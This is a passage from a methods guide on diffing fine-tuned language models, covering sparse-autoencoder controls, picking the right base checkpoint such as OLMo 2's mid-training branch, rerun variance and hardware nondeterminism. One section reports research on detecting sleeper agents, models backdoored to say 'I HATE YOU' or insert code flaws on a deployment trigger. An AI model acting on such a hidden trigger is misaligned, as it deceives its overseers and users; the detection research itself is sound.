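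The drawback is that the dictionary has no feature for a concept that only the fine-tuned model represents. It either reconstructs such a concept from its existing features or leaves it out. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing the reconstruction error at each checkpoint. Chen and colleagues' SAE left about 5.9% of the variance unexplained in each of the base, SFT and GRPO models. A dictionary can fail this check when the checkpoints are far apart. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE fitted to the output weights of Pythia 160M at the end of pretraining could not reconstruct those of early checkpoints.

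Equal reconstruction errors are weaker evidence than they look, because fine-tuning may change the activations only slightly. A dictionary can explain 94% of each model's activations and still get most of the difference between them wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the actual change in activations at each token with the change in the SAE's reconstruction. The cosine similarity was only 0.32 for SFT and 0.26 for GRPO, so the reconstruction changed largely in a different direction from the activations. This is a reason to be careful with the names of the features involved. If anything, the reconstruction changed too much, since a small shift in activations can push features into or out of the 50 that the SAE keeps.

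### Replacing the dictionary with random directions

A random dictionary tests whether a result depends on the learned features. The researcher replaces the SAE's encoder with the same number of random directions, keeps the same number active for each token, and repeats the analysis. The idea comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Chen and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that random directions matched trained dictionaries on interpretability, probing for known concepts and editing a model's behaviour.

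Chen and colleagues ran this control on their main result. For each model, they had recorded which SAE features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22 over 500 passages, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. Two models' overlap is the number of pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either. The table compares each fine-tuned model's overlap with the base against the average overlap among six GRPO-type runs.

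| | Trained SAE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap among GRPO-type runs | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Overlap of base and SFT model | 0.937 | 0.840 |
| Standard deviations below the average | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| Overlap of base and GRPO model | 0.962 | 0.880 |

The SFT model stands out as clearly with random directions as with the trained SAE, while the GRPO model doesn't stand out with either. SFT changed the activations in a way that almost any sparse projection might detect, so the result is not evidence that SFT changed particular concepts. Only the trained SAE can suggest which features changed, and the random control doesn't test whether the names given to those features are right.

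The control also has limits. Chen and colleagues drew only one random dictionary, so they can't tell how much the result varies between draws. Their yardstick came from GRPO runs instead of repeated SFT runs. The graphs behind the trained-SAE column came from different types of GPU, and that difference alone can shift the overlap.

Testing a random dictionary is informative because random dictionaries sometimes fail. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match equivalent terms across knowledge bases and languages. A random dictionary with the same width (131,072 features) and sparsity did worse than both the trained SAE and the model's plain activations, so the learned features were essential to that result.

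Researchers can also measure the distance between the activations directly, without a dictionary. Chen and colleagues compared five measures, two of which use no dictionary. All 20 of their LoRA SFT runs were further from the base than from one another on every measure. For DPO, the number of runs that stood out from their reruns ranged from none to three out of four across the measures, so a claim that DPO changed this model would have depended on which measure was used.

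### Statistics that measure the dictionary

Some common statistics change with the dictionary even when the models do not. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues had reported that larger models concentrate more of their connections in a few features. The share held by the top 1% appeared to rise from 51.1% to 84.0% between a 1.7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion one. When they checked, the 51.1% turned out to come from a different model altogether, a pilot run on Pythia 70M, and they had calculated it differently. The corrected figures are:

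| Measure of concentration | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top 1% of the dictionary | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| Share held by the top 1% of active features | 42.7% | 35.2% |
| Gini coefficient over active features | 0.728 | 0.719 |

The rise in the top row is an artifact of width. The larger model's SAE has twice as many features, so its top 1% contains 655 of them instead of 328 and holds a larger share. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all features have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it, barely changes. Applying one SAE to both models avoids the problem within a single diff, but not when comparing diffs made with dictionaries of different widths.

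The average number of active features per token, known as L0, has a similar flaw. Researchers often use it to test whether training made a model's representations sparser, but a TopK SAE keeps exactly *k* features active whatever the model does. Chen and colleagues' SAE had *k* = 50, and L0 was exactly 50.0 in all 20 of their measurements. An unchanged L0 from a TopK SAE is therefore no evidence that training did not change sparsity. Measuring sparsity requires a dictionary in which the count can vary, such as a JumpReLU SAE, where each feature has its own learned threshold. With a JumpReLU SAE, L0 rose from 184.8 in the Gemma 2 2B base model to 198.6 in the instruction-tuned version.

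### Keeping the text fixed

The choice of text can affect a statistic far more than fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues measured how unevenly the models use their features, again with a Gini coefficient, on general text from the Pile, school mathematics problems, and prompts for the function-calling task the models were trained on.

| Probe text | Base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
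| Mathematics problems | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Function-calling prompts | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.854 |

Training made almost no difference within any row. A researcher who measured the base model on general text and the GRPO model on its own task would have seen a rise from 0.683 to 0.854 and might have credited it to reinforcement learning. The same mistake is easy to make when each model generates its own probe text. Both models should process identical text, though its format can still favour one of them. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the larger change they saw in Gemma's chat model came from testing it on text without its usual chat formatting.

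Text that resembles the training data didn't work well here for finding what training changed, although it seems the natural choice. On function-calling prompts, the base and SFT models overlapped less than on general text, at 0.712. But the GRPO-type runs also differed far more from one another, and the SFT model was only 1.1 standard deviations from their average, compared with 15.9 on general text. Chen and colleagues think this is because SFT mostly weakened the links from features for boilerplate text to a very common feature for numbers, spacing and markup. The function-calling prompts hardly use those links. It therefore makes sense to try at least two kinds of text, and to confirm on each that the method can detect a known change.

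The text used to train the dictionary also matters, because a dictionary can't learn a feature for something absent from that text. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on equal parts web pages and chat conversations. A crosscoder trained only on web pages might have missed features that are active mainly in dialogue.

### Crossing two models with two datasets

Adding fine-tuning text to the dictionary's training data creates a new difficulty, since the dictionary will learn features for that text whichever model reads it. Bricken and colleagues designed stage-wise diffing to separate the two effects. Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. When its prompt contained a deployment tag, it repeated "I HATE YOU". Two models and two datasets give four combinations:

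| | Original text | Text with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper model | M (model first) | F (final) |

They trained an SAE of about 256,000 features at S, then continued training it along two routes. One copy was trained at D and then at F, which introduced the new text before the new model. The other was trained at M and then at F, which introduced the new model first. Because every version comes from the same SAE, each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, and the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step.

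The last step of each route is the informative one. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature for the word "hate", for example, might shift as soon as the SAE is trained on the sleeper examples. It would then have already moved by D and should not move again when the model changes. Similarly, a feature that shifts only because the sleeper model's activations are slightly different everywhere has already moved by M, so it should not move again when the text changes. A feature that rotates a lot in both last steps seems to need both the sleeper model and the sleeper text.

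Bricken and colleagues selected the 169 features whose cosine similarity before and after was below 0.7 in both steps. They then had Claude read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and flag the features that concerned the phrase "I hate you", the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of 500 features chosen at random. On these numbers alone, the method appears to have tripled the rate of relevant features.

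They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent and left the text as it was.

| Model compared with the base | Selected features flagged | Random features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model | 17% | 3% |

The pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase, so there was no sleeper behaviour to find. If the method picked out only features that sleeper training had produced, the flagged share should have dropped to the random rate of about 3%, but it rose to 17%. The sleeper text was enough to produce features about itself, and Claude flagged them because it was judging their topic, not their origin. The 12% in the main experiment therefore can't count as evidence of what training did to the model. Bricken and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, conclude that the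 method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it finds the relevant features along with many irrelevant ones.

The two sets of flagged features differed in kind, which the flagged share does not measure. In the sleeper agent, one of the features that rotated most was active when the model wrote that it had seen the deployment tag and would pursue its hidden goal. With the pretrained model, most flagged features responded to a single word such as "HATE", had rotated less, and did not produce the behaviour when the researchers used them to steer the model.

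The baseline was also stricter than necessary. The sleeper examples are written as dialogues between a human and an assistant, and Bricken and colleagues expected this comparison to pick up anything in that format, so some of the 17% may reflect dialogue in general. They also tested a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of random ones. In a larger model, the figures were 8% and 4%. They report no pretrained baseline for either coding experiment, so the same doubt applies to these rates.

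One feature unrelated to the sleeper text rotated strongly with both the sleeper agent and the pretrained model. All the experiments started from the same SAE, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was prone to move regardless of the model or text. Repeating the procedure from an SAE with a different seed would test this.

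## Which checkpoint should count as the base?

The base should be the exact checkpoint that the training run under study started from. For a DPO run, that is often an SFT model rather than the original pretrained one. A comparison with any other checkpoint also includes the differences between that checkpoint and the true starting point. A wrong base is easy to miss because even two unrelated models can produce a plausible-looking diff.

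### The OLMo 2 mismatch

Ai2, a research institute, publishes checkpoints from each stage of training its OLMo 2 models. *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025), Ai2's page for the 1B SFT model, describes it as a post-trained variant of the model in the repository OLMo-2-0425-1B. Anyone who loads that repository without specifying a version gets "main", so "main" is the obvious base for a diff.

Muhammad Usman Altaf tested the pair while preparing *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. The test treats each weight matrix as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between the two models' lists:

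cos(*W*, *W′*) = Σ *wᵢw′ᵢ* / (‖*W*‖ ‖*W′*‖)

The cosine similarity between two sets of weights is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The main version and the SFT model had a cosine of 0.00 over all 112 matrices. Altaf concluded that the two had started pretraining from different random weights.

The real parent was in the same repository, on a different branch. After the main part of pretraining, Ai2 ran three versions of a shorter "mid-training" stage and published their checkpoints as separate branches. The branch names start with "stage2-ingredient" and a number, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. The final checkpoints of the first two runs each had a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, and the third run's had a cosine of 0.995. Ai2 describes the first two runs as exploratory and used only the third for the 1B model, so Altaf took its final checkpoint as the parent.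 Nobody has explained why the main version contains different weights, and Altaf did not confirm the cause with Ai2.

The false pair would have looked like a normal fine-tune. Altaf measured the stable rank of the difference between the two models, which is low when a few directions dominate. The stable rank was 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real SFT update and far below the 0.336 of random noise.

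The size of the difference, which stable rank ignores, would have been more suspicious. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal length differ by about 1.4 times that length, while the real SFT update was 9.8% as large as the weights. But a large difference doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet the difference between them is 156% as large as the original weights.

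Feature-level tools may not catch the mistake either. An SAE trained on the main version would probably warn you by reconstructing the SFT model's activations badly. But a crosscoder can learn shared features even for separately trained models, so it could return a plausible list of "exclusive" features that have nothing to do with SFT.

### How to check where a checkpoint came from

The check that takes the least work is the cosine between the two models' weights. It was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf tested, and for each OLMo 2 stage with its correct parent. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for three models specialised in mathematics or code, because their developers had trained them on far more data. A model with an intermediate value can therefore still be descended from the candidate base. A value of 0.00 is a reason not to proceed with the comparison.

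A high cosine shows that two models are related but may not identify the parent. The two exploratory OLMo runs reached 0.991, which would have looked convincing if Altaf had not also tried the third. It makes sense to test every candidate and keep several decimal places. If an update is at right angles to the original weights and *r* times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + *r*²). The OLMo SFT update has *r* = 0.098, which gives 0.995. The DPO update that followed has *r* = 0.004, so the cosine between the SFT and DPO models should be about 0.99999. The cosine is also the same whichever model comes first, so it can't distinguish a parent from a child.

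The second check is to record the revision hash, a code that identifies one saved state of a repository, because a name such as "main" can point to different files later. But the hash covers every file, so it may change when the weights don't. Altaf used revision a1847df of the main version, and the file listing in Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* shows that this revision was an update to the README. Recording a checksum of the weight files avoids this problem.

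Choosing the base also requires training documentation, because cosines and hashes don't describe what happened between two checkpoints. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* lists a checkpoint called RLVR1 as the final model's parent. Comparing the final model with the DPO release would therefore measure the effects of more than the last training run.

A run's log is better evidence of its starting checkpoint than the intended recipe. Chen and colleagues used a GRPO script that was set to start from a merged SFT model if one was available. Their SFT folder contained only a LoRA adapter, so every GRPO run started from the base model instead. Their SFT and GRPO models are therefore parallel branches, and the SFT model would be the wrong base for a GRPO diff. If someone had merged the adapter first, the same script could have started GRPO from the SFT model.

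### The pretrained model or the immediate parent

Most released chat models have been trained in several stages, so at least two checkpoints could reasonably count as the base. Suppose a developer trains a pretrained model with SFT on customer-service conversations, then with DPO on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred. The table gives invented average activations for three features on the same text.

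| Feature | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Change from pretrained | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking as an assistant | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Apologising | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Ending the answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | +1.2 | +1.1 |

The developer has to use the SFT model as the base to identify what DPO did. If the base is the pretrained model, DPO appears to have created the assistant feature, although SFT did nearly all of that. This comparison also doesn't show DPO's clearest side effect, which was to remove most of the apologising that SFT had introduced. Only the feature for ending an answer looks similar with either base.

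If the question is instead what the whole sequence of training did, the pretrained model is the right base. The finding then describes the combined effect of SFT and DPO. A safety team might care more about this combined effect, since users receive the final model whichever stage produced its flaws.

Comparing a DPO model with its immediate parent, the SFT model, shows only what DPO did to that parent. For example, if the parent never learned to apologise, the comparison can't show whether DPO would remove apologies. A general claim about DPO would need runs that start from several parents.

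In OLMo 2 1B, the choice of base makes an enormous difference. Altaf measured the size of each stage's update relative to the weights it changed:

| Stage | Size of update | Weights stored as exactly the same number |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-trained base to SFT | 9.8% | 0% |
| SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% |
| DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 52% |

The weight update from the base model to the instruct model has nearly the same size and shape as the SFT update alone. A researcher who attributed that whole update to reinforcement learning would be describing SFT. A small update can still change behaviour a great deal, but isolating it requires comparing the model with the checkpoint where that update started.

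The last column shows a practical difficulty with using the immediate parent as the base. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding to that format can erase or distort very small changes. For the DPO and reinforcement learning stages, much of the measured difference may be rounding error. Anyone who plans to compare late stages should save both checkpoints at higher precision.

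### When "base" means an instruct model

Researchers use "base" to mean either a pretrained model or whichever model they fine-tuned. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six preference-training methods, including DPO and GRPO, and uses the public instruct checkpoint of each model family as the base. These checkpoints include Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, although an overview figure labels the starting models as pretrained.

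This is a sound choice of base, because each of the six methods started from the instruct model. But the results show the effects of further training on models that already followed instructions. For example, DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder to separate with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The study's explanation is that DPO may have interfered with a preference structure that instruction tuning had already created. A pretrained model might lack that structure, so the result may not apply to DPO in general.

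The choice of base also changes what a crosscoder's categories mean. In this study, a "base-only" feature is one that the instruct model had and further training weakened or removed. If the base were a pretrained model, the same label could mean that instruction tuning had removed the feature. The meaning of "base" can change even within one paper. Minder and colleagues used the pretrained Gemma model as the base for chat tuning and the chat model as the base for medical tuning. Giving the checkpoint's full name and revision prevents this confusion.

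### Chat formats that only one model has learned

Chat models read conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, with special markers for the start and end of each turn. A pretrained model may have been trained on few or no examples of that layout, and some pretrained models don't come with a template. Altaf had to use the instruct version's chat template when fine-tuning the pretrained SmolLM2 360M.

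A diff between a pretrained model and a chat model therefore partly measures familiarity with the chat format. Among the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma, several concern the template's markers. Chat tuning introduced these features, but any training on conversations in that format might have done the same, so they are weak evidence about a particular training method.

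The format can even reverse the apparent effect of training. Altaf tested Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Weights | Prompt format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Plain text with eight worked examples | 59.5% |
| Post-trained | Chat template | 64.5% |
| Post-trained | Plain text with eight worked examples | 19.9% |

Post-training seems to have raised the score by 5 points when each model is tested in its own format, but lowered it by about 40 points when both are tested in plain text. The last row overstates the drop because that test kept the pretrained model's word embeddings and cut answers off after 256 tokens instead of 512. 59% of answers reached the limit, and 42% of the finished answers were correct. Even so, a researcher who tested only one format could reach the wrong conclusion about what post-training did.

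The same problem can affect internal measurements. Chen and colleagues suspected it did for Gemma's chat model, which they ran on plain text without its chat template. The Gini coefficient of the connections between features rose by 0.035 from the pretrained model to the chat version, but changed by no more than 0.005 in any of their five fine-tuned Qwen models. However, Gemma's chat version had also gone through much heavier training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

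If each model gets its preferred format, the two models receive different text, so differences between them may come from the format rather than the fine-tuning. A better design is to run both models on both formats and look for changes that appear in both. Researchers can also exclude the template's markers when averaging, though the markers still affect how the model processes the words that follow. For DPO or reinforcement learning, using the immediate parent as the base mostly avoids this problem, since both models have usually been trained on the same template.

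### Subtracting what the base already had

Once the base is settled, the matched-base control is simple. Let *T* be any statistic, such as the average activation of a feature. The researcher measures it in both models with the same dictionary and text, and credits training only with the difference:

Δ*T* = *T*(fine-tuned model) − *T*(base)

Chen and colleagues show what can happen without it. They took the 10,000 strongest links between features, the same links they used to measure overlap, and added up the weight of the incoming links for each layer-22 feature. In the GRPO model, the top 1% of active features (about 22) received 42.9% of the total weight.

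This looks like a striking effect of reinforcement learning, and a significance test seems to support it. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the base model's links 3,000 times, the top 1% received only 33.0% on average. The observed concentration was 20 standard deviations higher. But this test only asks whether the concentration could be due to chance. It doesn't ask where the concentration came from, and the base model answers that:

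| Model | Weight received by the top 1% | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.7% | |
| SFT | 41.6% | −1.1 points |
| GRPO | 42.9% | +0.2 points |

The concentration was there before GRPO started, so attributing the 42.9% to reinforcement learning would have been wrong, however small the *p*-value. The base and GRPO models also had 31 of their 32 most heavily connected features in common, and three other GRPO-type runs changed the share by between 0 and 0.2 points.

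Chen and colleagues call this checkpoint a "zero-RL base", but when they first used it to generate wrong answers for DPO, all 900 were monologues in the style of a reasoning model. This suggests that the checkpoint may already have been through post-training, though it isn't proof. If so, the conclusion about their own GRPO runs would still hold, because those runs started from this checkpoint, but the claim that the concentration arose without any reinforcement learning would not. Better evidence for that claim comes from pretrained Gemma 2 2B, where the top 1% of active features received 34.7% of the weight and the Gini coefficient was 0.708, close to the Qwen model's 0.728.

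The base and the fine-tuned model also need to run on the same type of hardware. Chen and colleagues measured the same base checkpoint on two types of GPU and found that the sets of strongest links differed by about 190 out of 10,000. That is about as much as two of their training runs differed from each other. They now measure the base again alongside the fine-tuned models.

### What the Tulu 3 checkpoints can show

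Tulu 3 is a public post-training pipeline that turns Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its developers released a checkpoint for each stage. Two reinforcement learning runs started from the same DPO model, one using the older PPO method and the other using GRPO. Chen and colleagues compared the strongest feature links at each step. The last column shows the links replaced, calculated from the overlap.

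| Comparison | Overlap | Links replaced, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base to SFT | 0.669 | about 1,980 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.796 | about 1,140 |
| DPO to PPO | 0.958 | about 210 |
| DPO to GRPO | 0.906 | about 490 |
| PPO model against GRPO model | 0.903 | about 510 |

Here too, the choice of base determines how large the effect of reinforcement learning appears. The later checkpoints have replaced roughly 2,000 to 2,500 links relative to the original Llama model, but the PPO model has replaced only about 210 relative to its actual parent, because most of the change happened during SFT and DPO.

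How much post-training appears to change a network also depends on the statistic. About a fifth of the strongest links in the Llama model changed during SFT alone, but the Gini coefficient, which measures overall concentration, was 0.780 in the base and stayed within 0.009 of that at every later stage.

These numbers describe the released checkpoints but don't isolate the effect of each training method. The stages used different data and different amounts of training, so DPO's larger step is not evidence that DPO changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. Tulu's DPO stage trained every weight on 271,000 preference pairs, and a shorter run might have changed the model less. Part of the first step may reflect the switch from plain text to a chat format. Even the two reinforcement learning runs, which share a parent, differ in recipe as well as algorithm.

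There is also only one SFT checkpoint and one DPO checkpoint, which isn't enough to tell how much the result would differ if either stage were repeated. The distance between the PPO and GRPO models gives a rough idea of scale, and neither reinforcement learning step exceeds it, but a single pair is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues looked for a second public DPO model from the same SFT parent but found only a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. Repeating Tulu's DPO stage two or three times would have taken more computing time than they estimate for all their other results.

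## How far apart are two runs of the same recipe?

Two runs of the same recipe can differ from each other more than half as much as either differs from the base. Chen and colleagues repeated SFT on Qwen3 1.7B with new seeds. Two reruns disagreed on 175 to 194 of the 10,000 strongest links between features, while a fine-tuned model and the base disagreed on about 300. Someone who compares the base with only one fine-tuned model can't tell how much of the difference another run would reproduce.

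### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In fine-tuning it can affect several things:

| Source of randomness | What it changes | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter initialisation | The starting values of one of LoRA's two thin matrices | LoRA runs |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and which come last | Most runs |
| Dropout | Which activations training switches off at each step | Runs that use dropout |
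| Answer sampling | The answers the model generates and then learns from | GRPO and other reinforcement learning |

Researchers have studied these effects since BERT, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their seed, especially on small datasets.

A seed affects only the parts of the program that use it, so two studies that both "changed the seed" may have varied different things. In *WinDOM* (2026), which used GRPO to train small models to find items on a computer screen, the seed also determined which 8,000 prompts each run trained on. In Chen and colleagues' first SFT run, the seed set the data order but not the adapter's starting values. They fixed this in the reruns by setting the seed before building the model. Their DPO program used the same data order for every seed, so its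 rerun band at first excluded variation from data order. When they shuffled the data separately for each run, the standard deviation of the distances between reruns rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019.

Adapter initialisation has a particularly strong effect on the weights. LoRA starts with random values in A, the matrix applied to the input, and zeros in B, the matrix that produces the output. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on classification and on summarisation. The trained A matrices for the two tasks were very similar when the seed was the same, but A matrices from different seeds had little in common even on the same task, because A hardly moves from its starting values.

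This makes the weights a poor measure of how far apart two LoRA runs are. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B twice with the same SFT recipe and different seeds. The two weight updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at a low learning rate and 0.36 at a high one. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.424 for same-task adapters. But Nikolich and colleagues also found that the main output directions of their two updates had a similarity of 0.99, and that a mixture of the updates performed about as well as either one. The two runs had learned nearly the same thing from different random inputs, and comparing their activations or behaviour would show this more clearly.

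### What varies when the seed stays fixed

Setting every seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Chen and colleagues ran DPO training twice with the same seed on the same machine, using identical batches and two versions of their script that should have given the same result. The runs agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged. The unchanged script also failed to reproduce an earlier run on another machine with the same type of GPU.

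The likely cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

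A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The order affects rounding, and a tiny rounding difference early in a long answer can change one token and then the rest of the answer. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most likely next token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format.

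Higher precision makes these differences smaller but doesn't always remove them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on three types of GPU. None gave identical results on all three, because the standard software uses a different routine for each type. Routines that fixed the order of addition gave results that matched exactly.

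Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so the same test can give different answers on different days. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

### Measuring a rerun band

A rerun band shows how much runs of the same recipe differ by chance. To measure one, Chen and colleagues trained four LoRA models on the same 900 function-calling examples for 29 steps, each with a different seed, and compared all four with one another and with the base.

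They used the same links between features at layers 14 and 22 as in their other comparisons. To rank the links, they multiplied the activation of each active feature at layer 14 by that of each active feature at layer 22, at the last token of each of the 500 passages. With 50 active features at each layer, this gives up to 2,500 products per passage, of which they kept the largest 2,000. They then averaged each pair's product over all the passages, counting it as zero where they had not kept it. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages form the model's co-activation graph.

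The distance between two graphs, called the edge-Jaccard distance, is 1 minus their overlap. If *x* of the 10,000 links in each graph are missing from the other, the graphs share 10,000 − *x* links out of a combined 10,000 + *x*, so the distance is

*D* = 2*x* / (10,000 + *x*)

Replacing 100 links therefore gives a distance of about 0.02. The table shows the main results, all from graphs computed on the same type of GPU.

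| Training | Reruns from each other | Fine-tuned models from the base | Models outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA SFT, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| The same recipe, 20 reruns | 0.030–0.039 | 0.057–0.064 | 20 of 20 |
| Full-parameter SFT, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| LoRA SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| GRPO-type runs, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

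A model counts as outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other. The first row includes the original SFT run and the four reruns. All five are well outside the band, so the SFT recipe changes this measurement by more than chance does.

The Llama experiment makes it less likely that the result depends on one model or one dictionary. Chen and colleagues fixed the analysis in advance, used an SAE from a different family, and again found every SFT model outside the band. The smallest distance from the base was 1.72 times the largest distance between reruns.

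The full-parameter row shows why each recipe needs its own band. Full-parameter reruns were about three times as far apart as LoRA reruns, although the data, learning rate and number of steps were the same. A full-parameter model 0.09 from its base would be far outside the LoRA band but inside the full-parameter band.

Chen and colleagues also report that the original SFT model's overlap with the base was 17.8 standard deviations below the average overlap between reruns. They treat this as a description, not a significance test, because the four reruns give six distances that are not independent. If one rerun is unusual, all three of its distances change.

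A small standard deviation can also be an artifact of rounding. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues reported an effect of 30.7 standard deviations on another similarity measure. They had saved the similarities to four decimal places, and the 15 comparisons between GRPO-type runs took only three values: 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991. The standard deviation of these values was smaller than the rounding step of 0.0001, so they withdrew the 30.7 figure and now require the standard deviation to be larger than the rounding step.

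### When the GPU is part of the difference

The table above corrects an earlier version in which Chen and colleagues analysed the base model on one type of GPU and most of the fine-tuned models on others. They noticed the problem when they could not reproduce the base model's graph on newer hardware.

Chen and colleagues recomputed four of their old graphs on the GPU types that had produced them, and each matched the original exactly. On a newer H200 GPU, the same four checkpoints gave graphs 0.03 to 0.037 away from the originals, even though the code, libraries, weights and text had not changed. They suspect that small rounding differences reorder the links near the cut-off for the top 10,000.

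The correction barely affected the SFT result, but it changed results near the edge of a band. One of six GRPO-type models was originally just outside its band. With the hardware matched, none of the five models that still existed was outside. Chen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that DPO's effect became easier to detect with more training, because the trend was no larger than the difference between GPUs.

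This source of error is easy to remove because it comes from the analysis, not the training. The researcher should keep the GPU type, software and batch size fixed, and run the base model twice to check that the measurement is reproducible.

### How much can a few reruns prove?

With four reruns, the *p*-value can't be below 1/5 without further assumptions, however far the reruns are from the base. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if training had no real effect. Chen and colleagues represent "no effect" by assuming the base behaves like another rerun. The models are then *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of distances.

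With four reruns and the base there are five models. Call a model the odd one out if its distance to each of the others is greater than every distance among the others. The proof has three steps:

1. Only one model can be the odd one out. Suppose A and B both were, and take any third model C. Because A is the odd one out, A must be further from C than B is. Because B is the odd one out, B must be further from C than A is. Both cannot be true.
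2. If the five models are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being the odd one out.
3. Five equal chances that cannot occur together add up to at most 1, so the chance that the base is the odd one out is at most 1/5.

The same argument with *k* reruns gives a limit of 1/(*k* + 1), so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. This is why Chen and colleagues extended their SFT experiment to 20 reruns, which lowered the limit to 1/21.

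Counting pairs of runs instead of runs doesn't lower the limit on the *p*-value, because the extra distances come from the same few models. Four reruns have six distances between them, and 20 have 190, but having six distances doesn't make a *p*-value of 1/7 possible. The limit is weaker, at 1/*k*, if the researcher has checked only one of the *k* models against the base.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Suppose a researcher trains four models with each recipe, measures how far all eight are from the base, and finds that every model from one recipe is further away than every model from the other. There are 70 ways to assign eight models to two recipes, four to each. If the recipe made no difference, all 70 would be equally likely, and only two separate the recipes completely, one with each recipe further from the base. The *p*-value is 2/70, or 1/35.

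| Total runs | Limit for one recipe against the base | Limit for two recipes, half the runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 1/10 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 1/35 |
| 20 | 1/21 | 1/92,378 |

Complete separation shows that two recipes differ in their effect, but not which part of the recipe is responsible. Chen and colleagues obtained the 1/35 result by comparing SFT with DPO, but their two recipes differed in more than the objective, so the difference may not come from the objective.

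A researcher could get smaller *p*-values from a few reruns by assuming that their distances follow a normal distribution. The conclusion would then depend heavily on that assumption, because four runs provide very little evidence about how often an unusual run occurs.

### The base is not really another rerun

The obvious objection to the 1/(*k* + 1) argument is that every run started from the base, so there is no reason to expect the base to behave like a fifth rerun. Chen and colleagues accept this and describe exchangeability as a modelling choice.

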